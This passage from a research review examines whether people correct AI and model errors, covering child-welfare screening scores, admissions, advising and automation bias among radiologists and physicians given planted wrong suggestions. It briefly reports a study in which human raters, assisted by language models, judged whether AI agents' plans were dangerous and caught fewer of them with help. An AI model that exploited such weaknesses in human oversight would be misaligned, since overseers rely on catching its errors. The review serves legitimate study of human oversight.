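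In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model answered 68.9% of questions correctly, and people correctly answered another 8.9% that the model got wrong. Always picking the correct answer when either had it would therefore have added almost nine percentage points to the model's accuracy. The best automatic rule, which chose between the two answers according to how confident each party was, added 0.4 points. For the questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers also showed participants its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Participants' accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. They were members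 of the public, and experts might have done better.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger study with 416 online raters and 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The most common answer among three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time, and a version of the language model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The raters' answer was right and Sonnet's was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, which left more room for improvement than Xu and colleagues had found.

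Shi and colleagues then compared these answers with those of raters who had help. In one method, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a reason. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, almost the same as without help, because two differences nearly cancelled out. Accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help on questions that Sonnet got right, but on questions that Sonnet got wrong, it was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without.

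In the other method, the language model Gemini broke each question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy with this help was 64.5%, two points higher than without it and about a point higher than Gemini's own. But on questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would see a modest success and miss that the raters corrected about 40% fewer of the model's errors.

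Seeing the right answer did not help the raters much. On a set of questions about deception by AI systems, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of the three was right, raters who chose one of the three picked the right one only 11% of the time. Help also made raters worse at recognising dangerous plans, a job for which agencies often want a human reviewer. In one set, unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the dangerous plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for raters with the two kinds of help.

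Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the differences. They also sorted the questions by the answers each model gave on its own, which did not always match the advice raters saw. Experiments that give doctors deliberately wrong advice test the effect of help more directly. Still, Xu and colleagues also found that suggestions helped mainly where the model was right, and Cabrera and colleagues saw people follow a model into errors that unaided people avoided.

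When people answered without help, their errors were less correlated with either model's errors (about 0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (about 0.60). This is a reason to keep people involved, because a person working independently can catch mistakes that a second model would repeat. Much of that advantage seems to disappear once the person sees the first model's answer.

### Weak models and flawed models

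When people were better at the task than the model, the final decisions were usually better than the model's, sometimes by a wide margin. Human review can therefore improve on a poor model, contrary to what some critics say. But the case for review is strongest when staff already predict better than the model, which is when an agency has the least reason to buy it. An agency that buys a model because its staff predict badly is closer to the experiments in which the AI was better and people lowered its accuracy.

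These averages also can't settle the argument because they don't show whether a model has a systematic flaw. A weak model's errors may be scattered at random, while a strong model may be wrong about one kind of case nearly every time. The AI in the bird task was right on 95% of ordinary items and 20% of woodpeckers. If woodpeckers had made up only one photograph in 50 and the rest had been ordinary, it would have been right more than 93% of the time and beaten most reviewers, despite its errors on woodpeckers.

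Both meta-analyses compare the average results of people and AI, so neither can separate these situations. The gain of 0.46 for stronger reviewers and the loss of 0.54 for weaker ones don't show whether either group would find a systematic flaw. Cabrera and colleagues built systematic flaws into their AI. People caught its errors on satellite images unprompted, missed many of its errors on woodpeckers until they were warned, and failed to correct its errors on hotel reviews even after a warning.

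Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that an agency might sensibly keep a reviewer who lowers average accuracy if she prevents rare but very serious mistakes. That argument needs evidence that she does, which shouldn't be assumed, since assisted raters were less likely to detect dangerous plans.

### When the model overtakes the expert

Whether the person or the model is better at a task can change within a few years. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares generalist doctors with a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and doctors with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

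With a gap that wide, it is too easy to show that AI helps people. A doctor who followed the system in a randomly chosen half of the emergency cases and ignored it in the rest would be right about 63% of the time. That is 16 points better than she would do alone, and a hospital could report it as a large benefit, but she would also make nearly twice as many errors as the system alone. The same effect may help explain why, in the 2024 analysis, people gained most from AI when it was better than they were, even though the pairs did much worse than the AI alone.

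Doctors may still have something to add to the Microsoft system's diagnoses. The study compared doctors and the system working separately, so it didn't measure how well a doctor would do when reviewing the system's diagnosis. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, points out that specialists usually handle cases this hard and that the study did not include them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* adds that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients and that a hospital study is planned. The system can also ask for more tests, which makes it very different from a risk score calculated once from old records.

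Much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, according to IT之家. After an upgrade, a hospital could therefore find that doctors who used to improve on the system's diagnoses now make them worse, even though the doctors are as good as before. It would have to measure the system alone, the doctors alone and the two together after each upgrade.

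## Have front-line workers caught a model's errors?

A software fault in Allegheny County allowed researchers to study the same question with real families, whereas a wrong answer in the experiments with birds and hotel reviews harmed nobody. For more than a year, hotline staff saw many scores that differed from those the model should have produced. The county later recalculated the scores, so researchers could compare the staff's decisions with both versions.

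The county launched its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the first version contained two models, one predicting removal from home and the other a new report. Both used records of child-welfare reports, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health for everyone connected with a call. Each model scored every child in the family, but the worker saw only the highest of these scores, with no reasons for it. If one child scored 15 for removal and a sibling scored 17 for a new report, the screen showed 17.

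Only the removal score counted towards the flag for a "mandatory" investigation, which staff need a supervisor's approval to set aside. A score of 18 or more for a new report did not trigger it.

The glitch caused some database queries for a family's records to wrongly return zeros, so the model might count no earlier reports for a family that had several. Scores also differed, usually by less, because the facts of a case changed after the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. Below, "shown score" means the score on the worker's screen, and "intended score" means the score the model gave when the county reran it with corrected inputs.

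In a later study of the same glitch, De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 10,946 calls from the period when staff had discretion and saw a score. The shown score matched the intended one in only 22% of these calls. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Only about 10% of scores were off by more than five points, but even a small error near the threshold could remove a flag. Of the 2,849 calls that should have been flagged, 1,958 were not. Only 41 calls were flagged in error.

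### How workers responded to wrong scores

In the first study, among calls with shown scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose shown score was lower than intended and about 30% of the others. If they had relied on the number alone, they would have treated both groups alike. They also investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest shown scores, but very few of those with the lowest intended scores. When a call should have been flagged but its shown removal score was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated as often as when the flag appeared.

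The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated families whose displayed score was 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others.

The tool changed workers' decisions. The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45% after the launch, but the rate for calls that deserved a flag rose from 58% to 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers neither ignored the tool nor followed it blindly.

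### Noticing an error or deciding independently

These results suggest that workers spotted the bad scores, but workers who never looked at the score could have produced a similar pattern. Suppose a worker decides every case using only the call and the family's file. Families with a shown score of 12 and an intended score of 18 will usually have more worrying files than families with a correct 12, so she will investigate them more often. A researcher who compares her decisions with the shown scores will find many corrective overrides, even though the worker never knew that any score was wrong.

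The hotline's routine encouraged this kind of independence. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Caseworkers gathered information, assessed the family and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then read the report and the score and made the final decision. Several staff said they treated the score as extra information rather than a starting point.

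Whether workers noticed the errors or just decided independently makes little difference to the families in these calls, because a needed investigation took place either way. The distinction matters more to an agency that hopes its workers will protect against a different model's errors in the same way. Workers who rely mostly on their own judgement will resist a bad score, but they will also gain less from a good one, so the quality of their decisions will depend on that judgement.

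The glitch also did not affect families at random. In the later study, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared calls with the same intended score, allowing for the type of allegation, the worker and the month. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for underscored families as for correctly scored ones, though they would have been equal if workers had simply restored the missing points. Among investigated families, the odds that the agency would offer services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times as high for the underscored ones. The glitch had apparently affected families who were in more danger than even their intended scores indicated, so part of the gap between 60% and 30% may reflect other differences between the families.

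The intended score is also an imperfect standard, because it is a forecast from a flawed model. If the model overestimated the danger to a family and a worker rightly closed the call, the comparison would count her decision as an error. Whether a family later received services is a more independent check, but agency staff make that decision too, and it provides no information about the families that workers chose not to investigate.

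### Flags that should not have appeared

The evidence that workers resisted scores that were too high is much weaker. In the first study, workers investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged in error, which suggests that they gave less weight to wrong flags. But with only about 41 wrongly flagged calls, as in the later data, the 57% could be off by 15 percentage points in either direction, so the difference may be due to chance.

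The later study found a slight sign of automation bias. Wrongly flagged calls had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated compared with similar calls that had no flag. When workers investigated them, the odds of the agency offering services or reopening a case were less than a third of those for similar calls. Both results would be expected if the flag pushed staff into needless investigations. Neither met the study's strict standard for statistical significance, so De-Arteaga and colleagues treat them as a hint. The results are compatible with the earlier comparison, because a worker can give a wrong flag less weight than a correct one and still be influenced by it.

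The reassuring finding therefore applies mainly to families whose risk the tool underestimated. When the tool overestimated a family's risk, the family's protection depended on a worker being willing to ask a supervisor to set the flag aside, and 41 calls are too few to show how well that worked.

### Bad inputs and bad models

Workers could correct for the glitch because they had access to the original records. If a query returned zero earlier reports but the file listed three, a worker could open the file and see the true number. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts may have helped, but could not test either. They also leave open whether people hired after the launch would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline workers'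 experience and their screening decisions, recommends that agencies with high staff turnover find ways to preserve institutional knowledge when they introduce an algorithm.

A flaw in the model itself usually doesn't show up in a family's file. Suppose a model correctly counts a mother's visits to a public clinic but treats each visit as a much stronger sign of danger than it is. The worker will see the same number of visits in the file as the model used, so nothing will look wrong. To correct the score, she has to know how strongly clinic visits predict harm, and she can't learn that from one family's file. The file also won't show her that the model's risk levels come from a different county, or that removal from home is a poor stand-in for abuse.

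The glitch is therefore evidence that trained people can make up for bad inputs to a reasonable model. That is useful because software faults are common, but critics of predictive models mostly worry about other flaws.

Workers improved individual decisions despite the bad inputs, but they did not fix the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had displayed the inputs, for example by showing zero earlier reports for a family they knew well. But they also suggest that workers might instead have trusted the display and stopped opening the files.

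### Racial gaps in scores and decisions

Cheng and colleagues studied something closer to a flaw in the model, its higher average scores for Black children than for white children. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whose corrected score was 15 or more. The policy would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

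Some workers told the researchers that they deliberately compensated for what they saw as a flaw in the tool. They believed it scored poor families too high, because public clinics and benefit offices supply data to the county while private therapists do not. Others said they ignored race and looked only at the children's safety.

In one call the researchers observed, the family had used public behavioural-health services more than 50 times, and the caseworker correctly guessed that the score would be very high (it was 20). But the child was already in custody, so she saw no point in an investigation. The custody status was outside information as easy to check as Meehl's broken leg. In another call, the score was only 11, but a caseworker wanted an investigation because an allegation of drug use came with young children, an earlier truancy case and serious dental problems. She said that one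 or two of these facts alone would not have been enough. Her reasoning is sensible, but people often find too many exceptions when they make this kind of judgement.

After the researchers wrote their paper, the county told them that it used different data and rules for excluding cases. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with new files from the county. The later glitch study adds a comparison in which the score alone would choose as many calls as the workers did. This comparison counts calls rather than children and uses the scores shown to workers.

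| Gap in investigation rates, in percentage points | Score alone | Workers with the score | Workers before the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 18 | 7 | 8 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, later study | 15 | 9 | 9 |

In every row, the workers' decisions were less unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been. But the gap in their decisions was about the same size before they had the tool, so they may have kept deciding much as they had before.

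A smaller racial gap also doesn't show that workers overrode the scores that were wrong. Suppose a model would recommend investigating 70 of every 100 Black children and 50 of every 100 white children, and a supervisor decides a random half of the cases in each group by tossing a coin. The rates become 60 and 50, so the gap halves even though the coin tosses are unrelated to any child's risk.

Cheng and colleagues' original figures fit widespread disagreement with the policy better than a targeted correction of its racial gap. They imply that workers reversed 31% of the policy's decisions to investigate Black children and 35% of its decisions to investigate white children. Workers also reversed 45% of its decisions not to investigate Black children and 40% of its decisions not to investigate white children. Both differences slightly favoured investigating Black children. The racial gap still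 narrowed because the policy chose so many more Black children for investigation that frequent reversals removed more of them. Cheng and colleagues note that workers widely disagreed with the tool and were probably not trying to reduce the gap itself.

Algorithmic scores can also improve workers' decisions. *Better Together* reports a field experiment with a different tool, in which access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. One suggested explanation is that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children when they might otherwise have relied on a stereotype.

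To judge whether the overrides in Allegheny County were improvements, Cheng and colleagues compared how often the policy and the workers were right. They counted a decision to investigate as right if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as right if neither happened. At first, the policy was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the county's new data, the policy was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now think their analyses support no clear conclusion about which was more accurate.

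Better data might not settle the matter either, because a child is more likely to enter foster care after an investigation, so an investigation can help produce the removal that seems to justify it. The workers also said they were assessing immediate safety, such as whether there was food in the fridge, rather than trying to predict removal. So even for this unusually well-studied tool, nobody knows whether the final decisions were better overall than those the score alone would have produced.

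### Admissions officers with two different scores

It would be unethical to give officials deliberately bad scores for real people, so Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, used two similarly accurate models at a highly selective American university. They trained one on a single year of the university's admissions decisions and the other on two years. Both predicted an applicant's chance of admission, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 when tested on past applicants. But their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

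Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. When the one-year model's score was three points higher, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants whose officers saw that score and 1.6% of those whose officers saw the lower one. When the one-year model's score was four or five points higher, the university admitted a larger share of applicants whose officers saw the lower score.

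Lee and colleagues can rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point, but their experiment was too small to rule out a one-point effect. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an extra point would raise a typical applicant's chances by about a quarter.

It is also unclear why the officers' decisions changed so little. They may have given the scores little attention, or used them while allowing for some error. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files needed attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. Officers could also read recommendation letters that the models did not use. An agency that attaches a flag and a supervisor's approval to a score can't assume that the score would affect its staff's decisions as little.

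The experiment also did not test whether officers can catch errors, because neither score was known to be wrong and there is no agreed right answer about who deserves a place. If both models shared a bias from the university's past decisions, switching between them would not reveal it.

### Advisers who know their students

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that college advisers use outside information. Their data come from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which 520 students received intensive support from specially trained advisers. The advisers could also see a prediction of each student's academic risk. After six years, significantly more of these students had graduated than students in a control group who received ordinary advice. But the trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much of the benefit came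 from the advisers' judgement.

To study that judgement, the researchers adapted the swapping test Alur and colleagues used on emergency doctors. They paired students with nearly identical records at enrolment and checked whether differences in the advisers' actions were associated with differences in the students' later results. Excluding students with missing data left 424 students and five advisers. Five of the 20 kinds of action passed the test, including correcting a student's schedule and developing a degree plan. These five made up 67% of the advisers' actions, so the researchers estimate that this share was "potentially expertly targeted".

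The advisers' notes suggest that they knew things the records left out. For example, one student had a medical condition that made long walks impossible. The adviser worked out a schedule with classrooms close together, and the student went on to get high grades.

Still, the 67% includes every action of the five kinds, whether or not the adviser chose it well. Three of the five kinds were associated with lower grades, perhaps because advisers recognised students in trouble or because the advice did harm. Students whose advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to return the next term, but students who already plan to return are also more likely to ask for one. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on actions and results alone cannot distinguish between such explanations, so they also read the notes.

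The pairing used only what the university knew at enrolment. An adviser who reacted to a course the student failed last term would therefore seem to have outside information, even though a model could easily include that grade. The researchers also had no record of the risk predictions the advisers saw, so they could not check whether advisers departed more often from wrong predictions than from correct ones.

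## What happens to doctors' judgement when the model is wrong?

In the studies of hotline staff, admissions officers and college advisers, researchers could rarely be certain which scores were wrong. Errors are easier to identify in medicine, because a biopsy or the later course of an illness often establishes what a patient had. Researchers can attach a wrong suggestion to a case with a known diagnosis, ask doctors to diagnose it themselves, and count how often they correct the error, all without putting any patient at risk.

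### Wrong suggestions on medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but were chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks.

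| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with right suggestions, but the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong ones much better. Even so, they misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The experiment did not compare radiologists with and without AI. Since the right suggestions probably helped, the gap between the columns overstates how much the wrong ones lowered accuracy compared with working alone.

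If the averages hold for the last 40 mammograms, the very experienced radiologists corrected about five of the fake system's 12 wrong suggestions and wrongly rejected about five of its 28 right ones. They ended up with roughly the 28 correct ratings they would have got by accepting every suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists corrected about two and wrongly rejected about six, so their review made the output worse.

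A later experiment tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the typical reader caught 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had failed to mark them. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, so at least some of the misses were errors of omission.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers rated them normal in 19 of 30 readings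 either way. This last result is encouraging but far from secure, because the study had only nine readers.

A recent study of trainees found an even sharper split by experience. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step 45.3% of the time when the estimate was wrong and 77.3% when it was right. For cancers, the figure fell from 92% to 48%. The performance of residents in their fourth or fifth year barely changed, at 89.3% and 90.7%.

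These trainees held up better than the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment, probably because their cases came as written reports, in which the abnormality had already been found and described. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, and often more. Anyone who knew what the described findings meant could see that the estimate did not fit them, and the senior residents' confidence in the AI fell to the bottom of a five-point scale. A radiologist looking at an image has to find the abnormality first, and a wrong suggestion can interfere with the search. Hotline staff in Allegheny County had a similar advantage with false inputs, which they could check against the file.

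### A model with a systematic flaw

Real models are often wrong about one kind of patient. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how such errors affect clinicians' diagnoses. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with sudden respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to have caused it. They judged two patients without a model and six with one. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

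*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith's account of the study for the University of Michigan, describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap that explained the prediction by colouring the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. For a biased model, the heatmap might highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age but not of pneumonia.

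| Accuracy of clinicians' diagnoses | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No model (baseline for both groups) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard predictions raised it. With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about two percentage points more accurate than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Jabbour told the university that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Here, the clinician would have had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone and conclude that the prediction was worthless.

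A clinician who sees only three biased predictions has little chance of spotting a pattern. A doctor who used the same model for a year would see many more, but she would also need to find out what her patients really had. Otherwise, a run of pneumonia predictions for old people would look plausible, since old people often get pneumonia.

### Wrong advice from language models

The 2023 experiments used a pretend system and a model that analyzed X-rays. Newer trials of large language models, which can generate fluent text about a whole case, have had more mixed results.

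*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial closest to the older experiments, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

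Physicians given error-free recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed recommendations. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower, at roughly 62%. That is a serious loss for people who had just learned to check AI output, but they still got most of the altered cases right, unlike the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

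*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered 70.8% of questions correctly without help and 82.6% with a language model. When a physician's own answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time. The physicians therefore did not always defer to the model, but they gave up about a third of the correct answers that it contradicted.

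Citations made the model's advice more persuasive whether or not it was right. Physicians adopted 34% of correct advice without a supporting citation and 77% with one. Their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35% when a citation was included. They seem to have treated the presence of a citation as a reason to agree rather than as a way to check the claim.

Both kinds of mistake also occur when nobody introduces them deliberately. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five real cases of rare blood disease. The physicians made a diagnosis alone, then saw ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses, and then saw its reasoning, and they could change their answer at each step. Less experienced physicians improved so much that they no longer differed significantly from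 the specialists, who gained little.

Yu and colleagues call the model's output biased when the correct diagnosis was missing from its list of ten. In a separate test on 158 patient records, a preview version of the model missed the correct diagnosis about 30% of the time. Physicians who saw a list without it rarely improved, and some got worse. Seeing the model's reasoning did not help them. This is weaker evidence of harm than the planted errors provide, because the analysis combined physicians who stayed the same with those who got worse, and a list without the right answer was unlikely to improve anyone's diagnosis. The physicians also rated these lists as unhelpful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they had recognised the problem in time.

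The most realistic of the newer trials distinguishes between errors that doctors take from the AI and errors they would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background, where the doctor couldn't see it.

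The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57%. When they could not see it, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47, or 40%, so seeing the suggestion does not explain all of the matches. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, Cusacovich and colleagues estimated that seeing the suggestion raised the match rate by 17 percentage points, but the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 37.

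Doctors also did better overall with the assistant, despite its many errors. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison favours the assistant somewhat, because doctors in the unassisted consultations could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter of cases and about 44 points better on the hardest quarter. This split probably exaggerates the real difference, because the researchers ranked cases by how well unassisted doctors had done on them. A case that those doctors got right by luck would count as easy and make the assistant look harmful. Still, wrong advice can do the most damage on easy cases, because doctors would get most of them right without help.

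### How much bad advice cancels the benefit

A model that helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong will help overall only if it is wrong rarely enough. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a standard prediction raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased one lowered it by 11.3. To estimate the break-even point, suppose that a share q of a hospital's patients belong to a group that the model gets systematically wrong. The average change in accuracy is then 2.9(1 − q) − 11.3q, which is zero when q is 2.9 ÷ 14.2, or about 20%. Above that share, the clinicians would do better without the model. If heatmaps accompanied the predictions, the break-even share would be 4.4 ÷ 13.5, or about 33%.

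These figures are rough. If both effects lie at the ends of their 95% confidence intervals, the break-even share without heatmaps could be as low as 3% or as high as 42%. The break-even share also covers only systematically biased predictions, not all wrong ones. The standard model made ordinary mistakes too, and the gain of 2.9 points already includes their effect.

An average can also hide harm to one group of patients. Suppose the flaw affects one patient in ten, all of them over 80. Average accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points, so a hospital that checked only the average would keep the model, even though its clinicians would be diagnosing patients over 80 much less accurately than before.

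The study of 46 physicians allows a similar calculation for ordinary wrong answers, if we assume that physicians working alone would be right on 70.8% of questions, whether or not the model is right. For every 100 questions with correct advice, they switch to the right answer on 18.8 of the 29.2 they would have missed alone. For every 100 with wrong advice, they abandon the right answer on 25.1 of the 70.8 they would have got right alone. The gains and losses balance when about 43% of the advice is wrong (18.8 ÷ (18.8 + 25.1)), so a physician could benefit from a language model that is wrong quite often.

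On the same numbers, physicians wrongly stick to their own answer for 10.4 of every 100 pieces of correct advice and rightly stick to it for 45.7 of every 100 pieces of wrong advice. Their review therefore improves on the model's accuracy only if more than about 19% of the advice is wrong (10.4 ÷ (10.4 + 45.7)). Between 19% and 43%, the physician and the model together would be more accurate than either alone. Below 19%, the hospital would get more right answers by following the model every time, and above 43%, by switching it off.

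Both limits would change if physicians and models find the same questions hard, as the 40% of matching errors in the Spanish consultations suggests they do. The limits also depend on physicians trusting a model that is wrong 40% of the time as much as they trusted this one, and some would surely notice the errors and stop following its advice.

### Planted errors and ordinary practice

Defenders of AI in medicine object that these experiments contain far more errors than real tools make. In the main part of the mammogram experiment, the researchers made 30% of the suggestions wrong. In the Michigan study, half of the cases with AI had flawed predictions or advice, and in the Pakistani trial, the group given errors saw them in half of its cases. Such high rates let researchers observe many errors in a short session, but they make the overall loss look larger than it would be in a clinic. By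 the calculation from the Michigan study, a model with bias in 5% of its predictions would still raise average accuracy by about two points.

The objection is sound for the overall effect, but it doesn't address what happens to a patient whose prediction is wrong. Rarer errors may even be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen 200 good suggestions in a row has little reason to check the next one. The Chinese and Spanish studies also found that high error rates occur naturally on difficult cases, although both selected cases for their difficulty and used language models that are now outdated.

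Some evidence on how doctors respond to unaltered model advice is reassuring. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians revised their plans after reading a language model's recommendations. They picked out the useful parts and made very few changes for the worse. However, a study of nine physicians provides little evidence about rare but dangerous errors.

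In experiments with written cases, accepting a wrong answer also harms no patient, and physicians might check more carefully if they were accountable for the result. They can't examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose the error. But they also aren't rushed by other patients waiting to be seen. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

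Trials with real patients show that AI can help a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several, including a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two radiologists reading each mammogram. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group, and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not.

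These results make it implausible that automation bias cancels the benefits of a good detection tool. Sánchez also points out that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or from designs with serious limitations. But trials of good tools cannot show that doctors would correct a bad tool's errors. The Swedish trial measured the whole screening process, and its higher detection rate could have occurred even if radiologists missed most of the cancers that the AI missed.

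### Errors that outlast the model

A hospital that discovers a flaw in a model can switch it off, but its doctors may keep making the same mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this with students and online volunteers, who looked at images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones meant the patient was ill, and the other half learned the opposite rule.

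A fictitious AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples. It was always wrong about the other ten, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. These ten were not hard to judge. In the second experiment, people without the AI got only 6% of them wrong, but people who saw its suggestions got 35% wrong. The researchers then removed the AI, and those who had used it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for those who had not. Those who had used the AI also leaned towards its mistaken answer on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which it had never classified.

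The third experiment found a stronger after-effect. Participants got 37% of the troublesome samples wrong with the AI and 33% after it was gone, a drop that could be due to chance. A second group started without the AI and got 7% wrong, then 37% once they saw its suggestions. About 81% of participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes, so knowing that a system is fallible is not enough to protect people from its errors.

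Doctors might resist better, since they have years of training, while these participants had only just learned the rule. Vicente and Matute tested the after-effect only in the next phase of the same task, so their results don't show how long it lasts. But *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased themselves, across a range of tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a later study that tests warnings as a remedy, describes a group of clinicians who unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

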